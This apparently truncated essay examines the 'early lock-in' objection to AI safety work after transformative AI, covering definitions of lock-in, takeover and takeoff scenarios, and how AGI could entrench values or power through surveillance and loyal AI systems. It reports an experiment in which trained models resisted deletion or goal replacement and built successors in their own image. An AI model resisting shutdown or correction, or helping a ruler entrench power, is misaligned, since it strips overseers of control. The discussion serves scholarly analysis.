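# Early lock-in as an objection to AI safety work after transformative AI arrives

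## The objection and the premises it rests on

The early lock-in objection is that AI safety research and governance matter only if people do them before very powerful AI arrives. People who accept it expect that arrival to fix the main features of the long-run future. One party might gain control over everyone else, the values of those in power might become permanent, or institutions might adapt to the new technology and then become hard to change. Most of the debate has taken place among philosophers and AI researchers in or near effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good. Many participants are longtermists, who think that most of what is at stake in present choices lies in the far future.

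### Arrival, takeoff and alignment

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ajeya Cotra (2021) gave a measurable version, economic growth of 30% a year, but called the cut-off arbitrary. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast host Wiblin (2026) that even a newly trained superintelligent system might resemble a brilliant graduate who excels at mathematics but lacks the experience that senior jobs require. Ord estimated that it could take anywhere from six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job.

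Arrival, the period in which the first transformative systems come into use, therefore has no sharp start or end. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, Ord compares it to walking up a mountain into cloud. The hikers cannot say at which step they entered the cloud, but once they are above it they know they must have passed through. In March 2026, Ord thought this blurred period had already begun, because a piece in *Nature* the month before had argued that existing systems should count as AGI.

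Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) describes a fast takeoff, which he associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence. In this scenario, an AI improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself, and within days or weeks it surpasses all of humanity combined. Cotra expected a more gradual takeoff, with growth passing through about 10% a year before it reached 30%.

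Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. A misaligned system with enough power might take over, so Ord described transformative AI to Wiblin as "the deadline for alignment". The phrase is apt for the first system able to seize control, because nobody could try again after a successful seizure. It is much less obvious that the same deadline applies to everything else people do about AI.

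Much work would remain even if the first systems did not seize control. Someone would have to align their successors, probably with the earlier systems doing much of the labour. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AIs more and more in their own safety work. Staff would have to decide how far to trust the output, because checking everything slows the work down but no longer checking may give the AIs the power to take over. Auditors would also have to inspect models and the firms that run them, regulators would have to enforce the rules, and governments would have to negotiate treaties and find ways to verify them. Ord gave Wiblin a Cold War precedent for verification. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their bomber fleets, and someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half and dragging the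 halves apart where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ideas like that tend to come after years of thought, and Ord complained that many people who call AI treaties unverifiable have thought about the matter for less than a day.

### Why the timing of the payoff matters

Training researchers and building institutions takes years. Forethought's essay lists doctorates, new research fields, new organisations and the training of students in AI safety among projects with large but late benefits. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years, so a programme begun in 2026 that needs twelve years to produce results has roughly an even chance of producing them after transformative AI arrives. Others expect it sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster whom Ord cites, gives a median of 2030 for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive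 tasks, which is about when a doctoral student who enrolled in 2026 would be finishing.

A book needs about five years to have an effect, and Ord sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so a book project keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. This calculation assumes that a book has no value if its effect comes after transformative AI arrives. Elsewhere in the same essay, Ord is milder and writes only that plans which mature after arrival are likely to suffer significant disruption. If the late book kept a quarter of its value, the discount would fall from 20% to 15%, which hardly matters. For the twelve-year programme, it would fall from 50% to under 38%, which could change a funder's decision. A book can go out of date even if nobody has locked in the future, but the early lock-in objection gives a broader reason to assume zero value, and it would apply to nearly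 every kind of work.

### Five premises

Written out in full, the objection needs five claims.

- *Ability*: someone becomes able to fix important features of the long-run future.
- *Timing*: they become able to do so at arrival, or too soon afterwards for useful work to fit in between.
- *Use*: they use the ability.
- *Completeness*: the features they fix cover nearly everything that matters.
- *No influence*: people working after arrival cannot affect what gets fixed.

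The Value Lock-In view, as MacAskill calls it, comes closest to a scholarly statement of these premises together. Its holders believe that we are approaching the invention of a technology that would let the people or machines then in charge maintain their values indefinitely and so control the rest of civilisation's future. MacAskill quotes Bostrom's judgement that the first superintelligence "might well get a decisive strategic advantage", one large enough for complete world domination, after which its goals would determine how every resource within reach is used. This covers most of the premises but not *No influence*, at least not explicitly, and Bostrom's "might well" is weaker than the objection requires. MacAskill describes the view in order to examine it, and goes on to argue that we probably do not live at the most influential time in history.

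The *ability* premise has the most direct support. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technologically feasible. Lock-in here means, roughly, an event that removes most of the uncertainty about some feature of the long-run future. A reader can accept their argument and still doubt the other four premises, because feasible lock-in may happen late or never, or may cover only part of what people care about.

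The usual argument for *Timing* is that transformative AI would speed up all research, including research into the technology of lock-in. But it would also speed up safety research, provided that people could trust the AIs doing it. Whether lock-in would come "too soon for useful work" therefore depends on how much good work gets done before lock-in, which the number of months measures poorly. Takeoff speed also matters. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that a slower takeoff gives institutions more warning and a better chance of having controlled or aligned AI labour to help them respond.

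*Use* seems trivially true if anyone able to make their values permanent would do so, but Ord is more hopeful about restraint in general. He told Wiblin that intellectuals around 1900 took it for granted that societies would breed or engineer superior humans once they knew how. By the time they did know how, people had decided it was wrong, and hardly any inspection was needed to stop them. The example shows that moral norms can hold back a technology that many parties could exploit. It applies poorly to lock-in, though, because a single party with enough power might fix the future for everyone, while a norm against cloning survives one laboratory breaking it.

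The objection's most demanding premise is that early lock-in would be *complete*. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists several developments that might have extremely persistent effects, including institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, the widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings and the deliberate design of new ones. These need not happen together or settle the same things. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the longer paper behind that summary, MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. That could mean that two thirds of the variance remains in every case, or that there is a one-in-three chance that everything gets fixed and a two-in-three chance that nothing does. The estimate is therefore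 evidence against near-certainty of complete lock-in this century, but it is little help in judging how complete a lock-in would be if one occurred.

*No influence* is easy to confuse with *Timing*, because either would leave later workers idle. But if several years pass between arrival and any lock-in, *Timing* is false, while *No influence* could still be true if, say, a closed government project listened to nobody outside it. People who work on AI safety currently have close ties to the leading companies, and Forethought expects that access to shrink if timelines are long, as the field grows crowded and governments or Chinese developers take a larger part. This gives some reason to take the possibility seriously, though Forethought is discussing a later arrival, and the years after arrival might go differently. A government that ran such a project would still employ engineers and advisers,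 who would also be working after arrival.

*Ability*, *Timing* and *No influence* also all depend on how long takeoff lasts. All three would be more plausible if it lasted days and less plausible if it lasted decades. Anyone who expects a takeoff lasting days therefore has better grounds for the objection than judging each premise separately would suggest.

### The strong objection and the weak one

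This objection can refer to two quite different claims. The strong version is that *only* work done before arrival matters for the long-run future, and it depends on all five premises. The weak version is that this work matters *more* per unit of effort than work done after arrival.

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as how much expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it for later. Defenders of the weak objection think the years before transformative AI arrives are more influential than the years after, while defenders of the strong objection think the later years have zero influentialness for the long run.

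The weak claim can be true even if several of the premises are merely possible. Ord argues in the Forethought essay, without mentioning lock-in, that an hour of direct work on safety and governance goes further now because the field probably attracts less effort today than it will in future. But the weak claim could also be false, because influentialness depends on what people know. MacAskill points out that later people may do more with worse opportunities because they understand them better. For example, someone planning an audit of a transformative system ten years ahead has to guess at things the eventual auditor can examine directly.

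A funder who accepts the strong objection should reject any project that matures after transformative AI arrives, whatever its cost or payoff. A funder who accepts only the weak version should discount the value of such projects and then compare them with others in the ordinary way. A slow project with a very large payoff can still be worth funding after a steep discount.

### An exchange on the EA Forum

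People more often assume the strong objection when making plans than defend it in print. One of the clearest discussions of this assumption is a short exchange from February 2021, in which Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA, asked Cotra whether work done before transformative AI could predictably improve the world afterwards in any way other than by improving the transition itself. For example, if the technology came in 2050 and the transition was over by 2060, would earlier improvements to institutional decision-making still help after 2060? Aird suspected that many effective altruists assumed they would not. He pointed out that countries, religions and political systems had survived the Industrial Revolution, and that people who pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before it had probably done predictable good afterwards.

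Cotra replied that, as a first intuition, the most compelling reason to expect an effect to last more than several hundred years is the possibility of lock-in, meaning technology that transmits values far more stably than anything available now. Cotra gave the example of a space probe programmed to create the kinds of digital life its makers valued, with error correction to prevent drift. Cotra suggested that many people may act as if nothing after transformative AI can be influenced because they expect such technology very soon afterwards, but did not endorse the view that nothing can be influenced.

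Aird's question was about work done in 2021. Such work might have no lasting effect, either because of lock-in or, separately, because the upheaval erases whatever came before it. *The future will be weirder than that*, a recent forum post, argues for the second possibility. It finds no obvious mechanism by which the politics of 2026 would keep any influence after AGI, and it treats even describing a post-AGI world under current law as an open problem. That may be a good reason not to spend money on today's statutes, but it doesn't support the strong objection, because if the old laws no longer hold, people will still have to write new ones after arrival.

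Aird answered that Cotra's account basically matched his own views, but he thought people were overstating it in three ways. They treat the "most compelling reason" as the "only reason", and so forget that effects can last a long time by ordinary means, as the abolitionists' did. They also treat a substantial chance that lock-in technology closely follows transformative AI as a near certainty, which amounts to treating *Timing* as settled. And they overlook lock-in events after the transition, which people might influence without shaping the transition itself, for instance through lasting political systems.

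Aird based this on his impression of his colleagues and did not say how many reasoned this way. He thought that a few leading thinkers had considered the question and reached a view, and that others had picked up a simplified version without noticing that there was a question. He still wanted more longtermist resources to go towards lock-in events before or around the transition than towards other ways of affecting what follows. That position is close to the weak objection, though he also thought it plausible that some of the resources should go elsewhere.

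## What it means for an outcome to be locked in

How complete an early lock-in would be depends partly on the definition of lock-in. Writers have used at least four, and the choice among them changes the answer in cases that matter to anyone planning to work on AI safety after transformative AI arrives.

### Four definitions

The most intuitive definition of lock-in is about what people can still change. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) considers an outcome locked in when key aspects of a civilisation's future have become "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* page similarly defines value lock-in as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Ord sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future they lock in. Extinction leaves a world without humans, unrecoverable collapse leaves a world without civilisation,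 and an unrecoverable dystopia keeps civilisation but in a terrible form.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by how predictable the future has become. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a non-trivial probability. The probabilities are those that an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours, while still treating the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random. The definition doesn't rely on anyone's personal beliefs because people can be wrong about what will last. Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in, after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others. They also use the term for cases that aren't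 permanent but last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the long-run future is.

Finnveden and his coauthors reject Ord's definition because applying it requires deciding whose options count, which is hard if someone has designed the beings in charge to dislike certain changes. Finnveden told Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism, that for AI systems with stable preferences, it makes little sense to distinguish strongly between not wanting to change something and being unable to.

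According to a summary by Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, Jess Riedel (a physicist and one of Finnveden's co-authors) had earlier used a narrower definition in *Value lock-in notes* (2021). It relies on Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. If an AGI singleton's values do not change over time, they are locked in, and the lock-in is global if it applies to all life that originated on Earth. Riedel was asking whether an AGI could permanently fix its own goals, and a single agent with stable goals is the natural case for that question. The definition is too narrow for general use because it excludes lock-in without a singleton. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes two countries that bind themselves to a treaty indefinitely by aligning all their military and police AIs with it. Neither country rules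 the other, so there is no singleton, but the treaty could last as long as any singleton's laws. The joint report, which grew out of about 50 pages of Riedel's notes, does not require a singleton.

In 2022 MacAskill defined lock-in as one ideology or value system taking control of part or all of the world and persisting for an extremely long time. By 2025 he preferred the term "persistent path-dependence", which describes an effect that could easily not have occurred, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes the expected value of even the very distant future. He chose these conditions to answer people who think that the effects of all our actions, except perhaps preventing extinction, eventually disappear.

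MacAskill objects to Ord's kind of definition because it misses societies whose rulers could change things but won't. He also rejects defining lock-in as a state of society that persists, because whether a state persists depends on how finely one describes it. In a footnote in *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), he gives the example of a "common-sense utopia", roughly a society like ours without its worst flaws, that lasts for thousands of years. Intuitively nobody has locked anything in, but under a coarse enough description the state has persisted. Under a very fine description, a society trapped forever in a cycle of boom and bust would not count as locked in, because it keeps changing. Formation Research, which defines lock-in as stability over a long period, accepts that the Great Wall of China counts under its definition and has to list separately the features worth worrying about.

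MacAskill calls Finnveden and colleagues' definition the best he knows. It covers cases where nothing visible persists. For example, if the United States or China came to dominate the world after the creation of aligned superintelligence, its government might change beyond recognition, but which country had won could still affect the eventual outcome. His reservation is that "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction have no sharp boundaries, so lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path dependence. He also found that the term confused people while he was drafting his essay, and he worries that it leads them to underestimate how much they could achieve through smaller changes of course.

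### Extinction, path dependence and entrenchment

Extinction is one kind of lock-in, since it determines whether there will be any humans. But it may not determine the rest of the future, because another civilisation could replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the cosmos if we did not at around 50%. If both chances were one half and independent, the chance that nobody replaced us would be one in four. Extinction would still leave open whether the replacements would be as good as we are.

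Ordinary path dependence is much more common than lock-in. Most people type on QWERTY keyboards because of an early choice that could have gone otherwise. Economists call this technology lock-in, but nobody expects it to affect the value of civilisation in a million years. Definitions differ on how long an effect must last. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in most important century*, reserves "lock-in" for billions of years and uses "dynamism" for change over decades, centuries or millennia. A regime that lasted a million years could pass Finnveden and colleagues' test. But if civilisation then survived for a trillion years, the regime would have covered one millionth of its history, which is too small to be the meaningful fraction that MacAskill requires unless the regime's effects outlived it.

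Entrenchment makes an arrangement harder to change, but not impossible, and it may or may not end in lock-in. MacAskill gives an example in which it does. The leaders of a world government secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". To reach lock-in this way, the leaders would have to keep reducing the risk of failure. If every step had a 90% chance of success, they would have about a 35% chance of completing ten steps, which take a little over 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of completing twenty, which take about 10 million. Finnveden and colleagues also expect that a dominant group could become more stable gradually, in which case there might be no particular moment when lock-in happened.

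### Some hard cases

Definitions of lock-in can differ on whether a regime is locked in when its ruler commands every army and could abolish it tomorrow, but never will. Under Ord's definition, the answer depends on whose abilities count, because change is easy for the ruler and almost impossible for everyone else. Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, the regime is locked in, since a well-informed observer would predict its survival. Riedel's definition gives the same answer if the ruler is an AGI. MacAskill regards cases like this as central to the idea of lock-in, and for practical purposes he seems right, because reformers gain nothing from the ruler's ability to change the regime if the ruler will never use it.

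Predictability causes a different problem. An outcome can be predictable because every attempt to change it would fail, or merely because nobody will try. Suppose a bad law will almost certainly survive because no one has thought of challenging it, but one competent campaign would overturn it. The forecast that it will survive is correct, and the law might even count as locked in, but a funder deciding whether to pay for the campaign should not treat the matter as closed. The early lock-in objection therefore needs a forecast that would still warrant confidence if capable people tried to change the outcome.

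A society might reflect on its values for centuries and end up unlikely, though still willing, to change its mind. Ord's definition would presumably not cover this society, since its members could change course whenever they found a reason to. Finnveden and colleagues' definition covers it, which they list as a drawback because they cannot distinguish such a society from one that rashly committed to its first guess. Finnveden went further in the interview, saying that their notion of lock-in was "not up to the task" of separating good futures from bad ones.

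Whether the society's views were locked in also depends on how it came to hold them. If nearly every society would reach the same conclusions after enough reflection, the conclusions are not path-dependent and fail MacAskill's first condition. The imaginary observer would have predicted them from the start, so the observer's uncertainty would never have fallen sharply. But if the conclusions depended on which books people happened to read in the first decade, an early event locked them in, and work done in that decade could have changed them.

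A constitution that only a vote can change is partly locked in, because the voting procedure is fixed while the laws can still change. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions like this as stable against everything except certain people's decisions, and they think this could plausibly be good. People working after transformative AI arrives could draft amendments and persuade voters, but they couldn't replace the vote with something better. A government that designed its own voters could choose their preferences, and so lock in the laws too without changing the voting rules. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs that someone has designed.

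Finally, Finnveden and colleagues count it as lock-in if many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and can never coordinate again. The lack of any common authority would then be permanent, though what each group does with its own region may remain entirely open. Riedel's definition excludes this case because the groups have made a singleton impossible. MacAskill thinks a star system would probably be much easier to defend than to conquer, so the first division of territory might last indefinitely. But he adds that this alone would not be lock-in, because ideas could still spread even if borders stayed fixed.

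### Measuring how much is settled

The voters and the colonists show that lock-in happens feature by feature. It also comes in degrees, which the law of total variance makes precise. Let V be the value of the long-run future. Variance measures how widely V might differ from its average, and at any time it divides into two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | events so far]) + E[Var(V | events so far)]

E stands for an expected value, and the vertical bar means "given". The first term on the right measures how much the best forecast of V depends on which events have happened. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once we know those events. Complete lock-in would reduce the second term to zero.

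Suppose that V runs from 0 to 100 and that one of two alliances, with equal probability, will come to dominate the world this century. If the first alliance wins, the future is worth 60 with probability one half, and 40 or 80 with probability one quarter each. If the second wins, each of those figures is 20 points lower. Before anyone knows the winner, the expected value is 50 and the variance is 300. Once the winner is known, the expected value is either 60 or 40, and these two possible values have a variance of 100. A variance of 200 remains whichever alliance wins, so the contest settles a third of the original variance.

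The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and so is in the same units as V, falls by only 18%, from about 17.3 to 14.1. For someone who starts work after the contest, the best and worst outcomes available still differ by 40 points.

A very different century can have the same fraction. Suppose there is a one in three chance that some group permanently fixes V at one of its possible values, with the same odds for each value as before, and a two in three chance that nothing is settled. The forecast moves to the exact final value a third of the time and otherwise stays at 50. The variance again divides into 100 settled and 200 remaining, but later workers now face either complete lock-in or none, rather than the partial lock-in they always face in the contest between alliances.

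### MacAskill's estimate and the completeness premise

In the formula, MacAskill's estimate that the variance will fall by about a third this century puts the expected remaining variance in 2100 at about two thirds of today's. He bases this estimate on personal judgement, not a model, and says he isn't confident that the events he has in mind will happen.

MacAskill's estimate counts against *Completeness*, the premise that early lock-in would fix nearly everything that matters. Even if the fall in variance were twice what he estimates, a third of the variance would remain in 2100. The estimate also covers a long period. He cites forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site, that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition, and 90% by 2100. If AGI came in 2045, the one-third fall he estimates would include everything settled over the following 55 years, and people working after AGI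 arrived could influence some of that.

If MacAskill is right, the chance of complete lock-in is at most one in three, provided that the futures that stay open are on average no more uncertain than ours is today. The chance could be higher if lock-in usually produced middling outcomes and the futures that escaped it varied more. MacAskill thinks the shift from a wide-open future to a largely predictable one might be sudden. His average is therefore compatible with a serious chance that the premise is true, but not with treating it as the normal case.

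MacAskill expects most of the fall in variance this century to come from events other than extinction and AI takeover, so those two together would account for less than a sixth of the present variance. Even if it succeeds completely, work that only prevents extinction and takeover leaves most of what will be settled this century to other decisions, such as who holds power and how people divide up space.

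A defender of the premise could reply that locking in one feature may be enough. In an essay in the same collection, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a model in which the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between zero and one. If someone permanently fixes a single factor at 0.05, the future can never be worth more than 5% of its maximum, however well everything else goes. *Against Maxipok* is a forum post on whether reducing existential risk should come before everything else. A commenter on the post finds a similar claim intuitive, that most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes would leave us with worlds less than 10% as good as those without any lock-in.

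The post summarises *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026), which rejects the idea that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. One of its arguments is that different groups may end up with different shares of the world's resources. A group with terrible values would then ruin only its own share, and the future's total value would be the sum of the value of each share.

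Even if the product model is right, it supports the completeness premise only when the locked-in outcome is bad. Fixing one factor at 0.05 makes improving the others nearly worthless, but fixing it at 1 leaves the others open and makes improving them worth more. For example, if people secure a good outcome on alignment before transformative AI arrives but leave the distribution of power undecided, the model implies that their success makes later work on the distribution of power more valuable. The strong objection requires later work to be worthless in this case too.

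### Open but not steerable

None of this shows that later workers could influence which of the remaining outcomes occurs. An outcome is open if nothing has fixed it yet, and steerable if deliberate effort can predictably change it. Work after transformative AI arrives can help only if the outcome is both open and steerable. In the example of the two alliances, either a vote or an unpredictable accident might decide whether the future ended up worth 40 or 80. The variance would be the same in both cases, but campaigners could predictably influence only the vote.

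Finnveden and colleagues mention the extreme possibility that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will choose to do over the next thousand years, though they think it unlikely. If it were true, lock-in would never happen and *Completeness* would be false forever, but people after arrival would still have no way to improve the distant future on purpose. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) uses two models to examine the related objection that our effects on the very long run may be nearly impossible to predict. That difficulty doesn't support the claim that only early work matters, because people working before arrival have to make the same predictions from further away and couldn't steer such a chaotic future either.

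## Whether advanced AI could hold values fixed for ages

If the future stays unpredictable forever, nobody will succeed in making their values last. Many rulers have tried, and all have failed so far. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would remove the obstacles that stopped them, which is the *Ability* premise applied to values.

### What has changed values in the past

Finnveden and his coauthors discuss four main sources of instability. The first is foreign intervention. Hitler wanted his Reich to last a thousand years, but other states destroyed it after 12. Japan had almost given up guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would face no foreign states. The second source is death, because successors rarely want exactly what their predecessors wanted. But AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing too. The third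 is new technology, which spreads new values, as the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. The fourth is rebellion, which succeeds when soldiers and police change sides or when the rebels beat them. A regime with loyal AI soldiers and a large enough advantage in power would be safe from both.

It is unclear how much each source matters. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons first, so a ruler who wanted permanence would have to deal with all four sources.

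### Storing values and correcting errors

Writing preserves values poorly. The Bible, for example, does not record enough of its writers' thinking to show what they would have thought about gene editing. With AGI, people could store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a human brain or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with an institution's founders. Later generations could ask it new questions. The values it preserved could be as complicated as the founders liked, and might include democratic government, a ban on certain weapons or reverence for a particular religion.

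A stored mind is a computer file, and files pick up errors. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and follow the majority. Suppose that there are three copies of one bit, and that each independently has a probability p of being wrong. The majority is wrong if two copies err or if all three do:

P(wrong majority) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion. Computation, like storage, needs protection, but the hardware required grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

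Finnveden worked through an example after a reader on the EA Forum asked what a billion years of reliable storage would cost. He used an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed that the computer resets all copies of each bit to the majority value once a day. An unprotected bit would have a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years. With three copies of each bit, a petabyte of data would still collect a million or more errors, but with five it would have a 99.99% chance of having none. Keeping five copies at each of five sites would also guard against earthquakes and careless staff, and would take 25 times the original storage. That would be expensive for all of a civilisation's data but cheap for the minds of a few decision-makers.

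The daily reset is essential because almost every bit would flip at some point over a billion years. If nobody repaired the copies, the majority would end up meaningless. Even this easiest part of the scheme needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace broken hardware.

### Flaws that every copy shares

The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose one error in a hundred comes from a flaw in all three copies, such as a mistake in the file they were made from. The chance of a wrong majority is then at least one in a hundred million, more than 3,000 times the earlier figure, and a thousand more copies with the same flaw would not bring it below that level. If every error were shared, three copies would be no better than one. Finnveden and colleagues consider independence a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for larger accidents, such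 as a meteor hitting the computer.

Shared flaws in reasoning are harder to deal with than meteors. One commenter on the forum imagined a civilisation devoted to maximising pleasure, where an AI finds an argument that a new design of matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but every reviewer accepts it because all the civilisation's AIs share the same weakness in reasoning. The civilisation then fills its territory with something its founders never wanted, while believing it has stayed loyal to them.

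A respondent in the same discussion suggested repeating the reasoning under many different conditions and having many people and AIs review it. That helps only if some of the reviewers lack the flaw. The respondent called the most conservative option, stopping every AI from doing anything that resembles philosophy, a bad idea. The commenter doubted that anyone could build a filter for this and questioned whether feasibility was the right thing to ask about. If the only workable method of lock-in threw away 99% of the universe's potential value, the commenter argued, that loss would matter more than the method's feasibility. Such a method would still count as feasible for the early lock-in objection, though, because a ruler might not care about the loss.

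### Preventing value drift

Value drift is an unwanted change in a system's goals, and it can happen even without hardware errors. AIs that act in the world have to keep learning about it. AGI might hold its values as people seem to, as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, which learning could change. If its goals were instead stored in a separate file, learning would not change them, and protecting the file would be enough. Goals also depend on concepts that can change. An AI instructed to protect "people" would have to decide whether that included brain emulations once they existed.

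Under Finnveden and colleagues' main remedy, the institution handles a difficult case by starting a fresh copy of the original stored mind, telling it what it needs to know and asking for a ruling. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes an AGI built to enforce a constitution and compares consulting such a copy to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Since a biased briefing could produce a biased ruling, the institution would start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue about how to brief the next ones. AIs whose jobs require long experience would work under supervisors with less experience, which would have had less opportunity to drift. Majority votes would remove drift that was effectively random.

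A fresh copy is trustworthy largely because it has learned nothing since its makers tested it. After ten thousand years of change, it might need so much briefing to understand a question that the briefing would cause its values to drift. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid any information that reliably divided its judges, or even halt technological progress so that no new questions arose. Testing could also miss an AI that would misbehave only when it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The institution would then have to rely on supervision or on reading the AI's internal computations, which Finnveden and colleagues think would more likely than not become possible for an institution willing to invest in it. They also warn that if AIs can be harmed, repeatedly resetting and testing them might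 be a moral catastrophe.

### Keeping rivals and disasters away

An institution that solved all of this could still lose a war, so the argument assumes that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then give every essential job to loyal AIs, so opponents could not bring it down by going on strike. They would have to act against it, and AIs could watch them. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using that much to watch one person all year would have cost about $88,000. If prices kept falling at past rates, which range from 6-fold to 300-fold per decade, this would drop to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years. Much less surveillance might be enough. Finnveden and colleagues think the institution would mainly need to control very destructive weapons and unauthorised travel into space. They are least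 sure about cybersecurity, because a hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

Natural disasters look manageable for advanced AIs. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust and killing crops, which AIs running on nuclear power would not need. A society as fragile as ours would face more risk. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of a natural existential catastrophe, and at that constant rate such a society would have only a 37% chance of surviving a million years.

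### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill adds several mechanisms in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, some of which need no dominant institution, though his example of immortality involves one. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference the regime might have lasted indefinitely. Immortality also strengthens the motive for holding on to power, since death would no longer limit how long rulers could enjoy it.

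A dictator who could design future citizens could make them approve of the dictatorship, and would then have little need to watch them. But a free society could also end up with fixed values. MacAskill cites Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and suspects that moral progress may work the same way. If each generation makes sure that the next one shares its morals, that process stops, even if nobody planned it.

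People might also edit their own beliefs and preferences. A religious believer could choose a faith that no evidence could change, or someone could adopt a self-protecting preference, such as wanting to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to. MacAskill expects that social pressure could spread the practice well beyond extremists, for instance by encouraging people to make their hatred of some opinion permanent. This would affect the long run only if people who edited themselves also held power for a very long time.

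Technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has discovered every major technology, removes inventions as a cause of upheaval, though it doesn't itself preserve any particular values. Excellent forecasting would also help rulers avoid the kind of mistake that led earlier rulers to lose power.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides some experimental evidence about designed successors. Hao and Ho trained versions of five publicly available models to give different accounts of what "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters or its preferences. The training dialogues expressed no wishes and recommended no actions. Even so, models that identified with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to delete them. Models that identified with their preferences became 24 points more likely to resist having them replaced,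 while those that identified with their goals became only 8 points more likely to resist having their goals replaced. When given control over a successor, models that identified with something copyable tended to build it as a continuation of themselves.

The models chose between options in written scenarios, which is very different from running a laboratory. But the results suggest that AIs that design other AIs might pass on their own characteristics without being told to. They also suggest that developers could influence what gets passed on, since about 1,200 short dialogues were enough to change what a model tried to protect.

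### How much Finnveden and colleagues claim

*AGI and lock-in* examines what would be feasible but says little about how likely anyone is to do it, and it allows that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals they could not later change. Finnveden and colleagues also do not claim that extreme stability would be possible as soon as AGI exists, because developing AI with the right characteristics could take more time. They offer no direct support for the *Timing* premise.

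The argument depends on solving the alignment problem, but a fairly easy version would be enough. The AIs would need only human-level ability, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban better but less loyal rivals. Their values would not have to match the founders' exactly. A ruler might reasonably choose one imperfect handover to an AI that kept its values rather than thousands of imperfect handovers between human generations.

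Finnveden and colleagues regard the arguments about storing information and preventing disruption as solid. They are less certain about aligning AIs and keeping them aligned, because they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. Still, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology altogether. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel and perhaps dealing with aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for that long, and they consider a probability of at least 20% fairly robust.

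A million years of stagnation would count as lock-in by their definition. It is also the easiest kind of lock-in to achieve, so the *Ability* premise is strongest for rulers who would accept an extremely poor future to keep control of it.

### Hanson's objections

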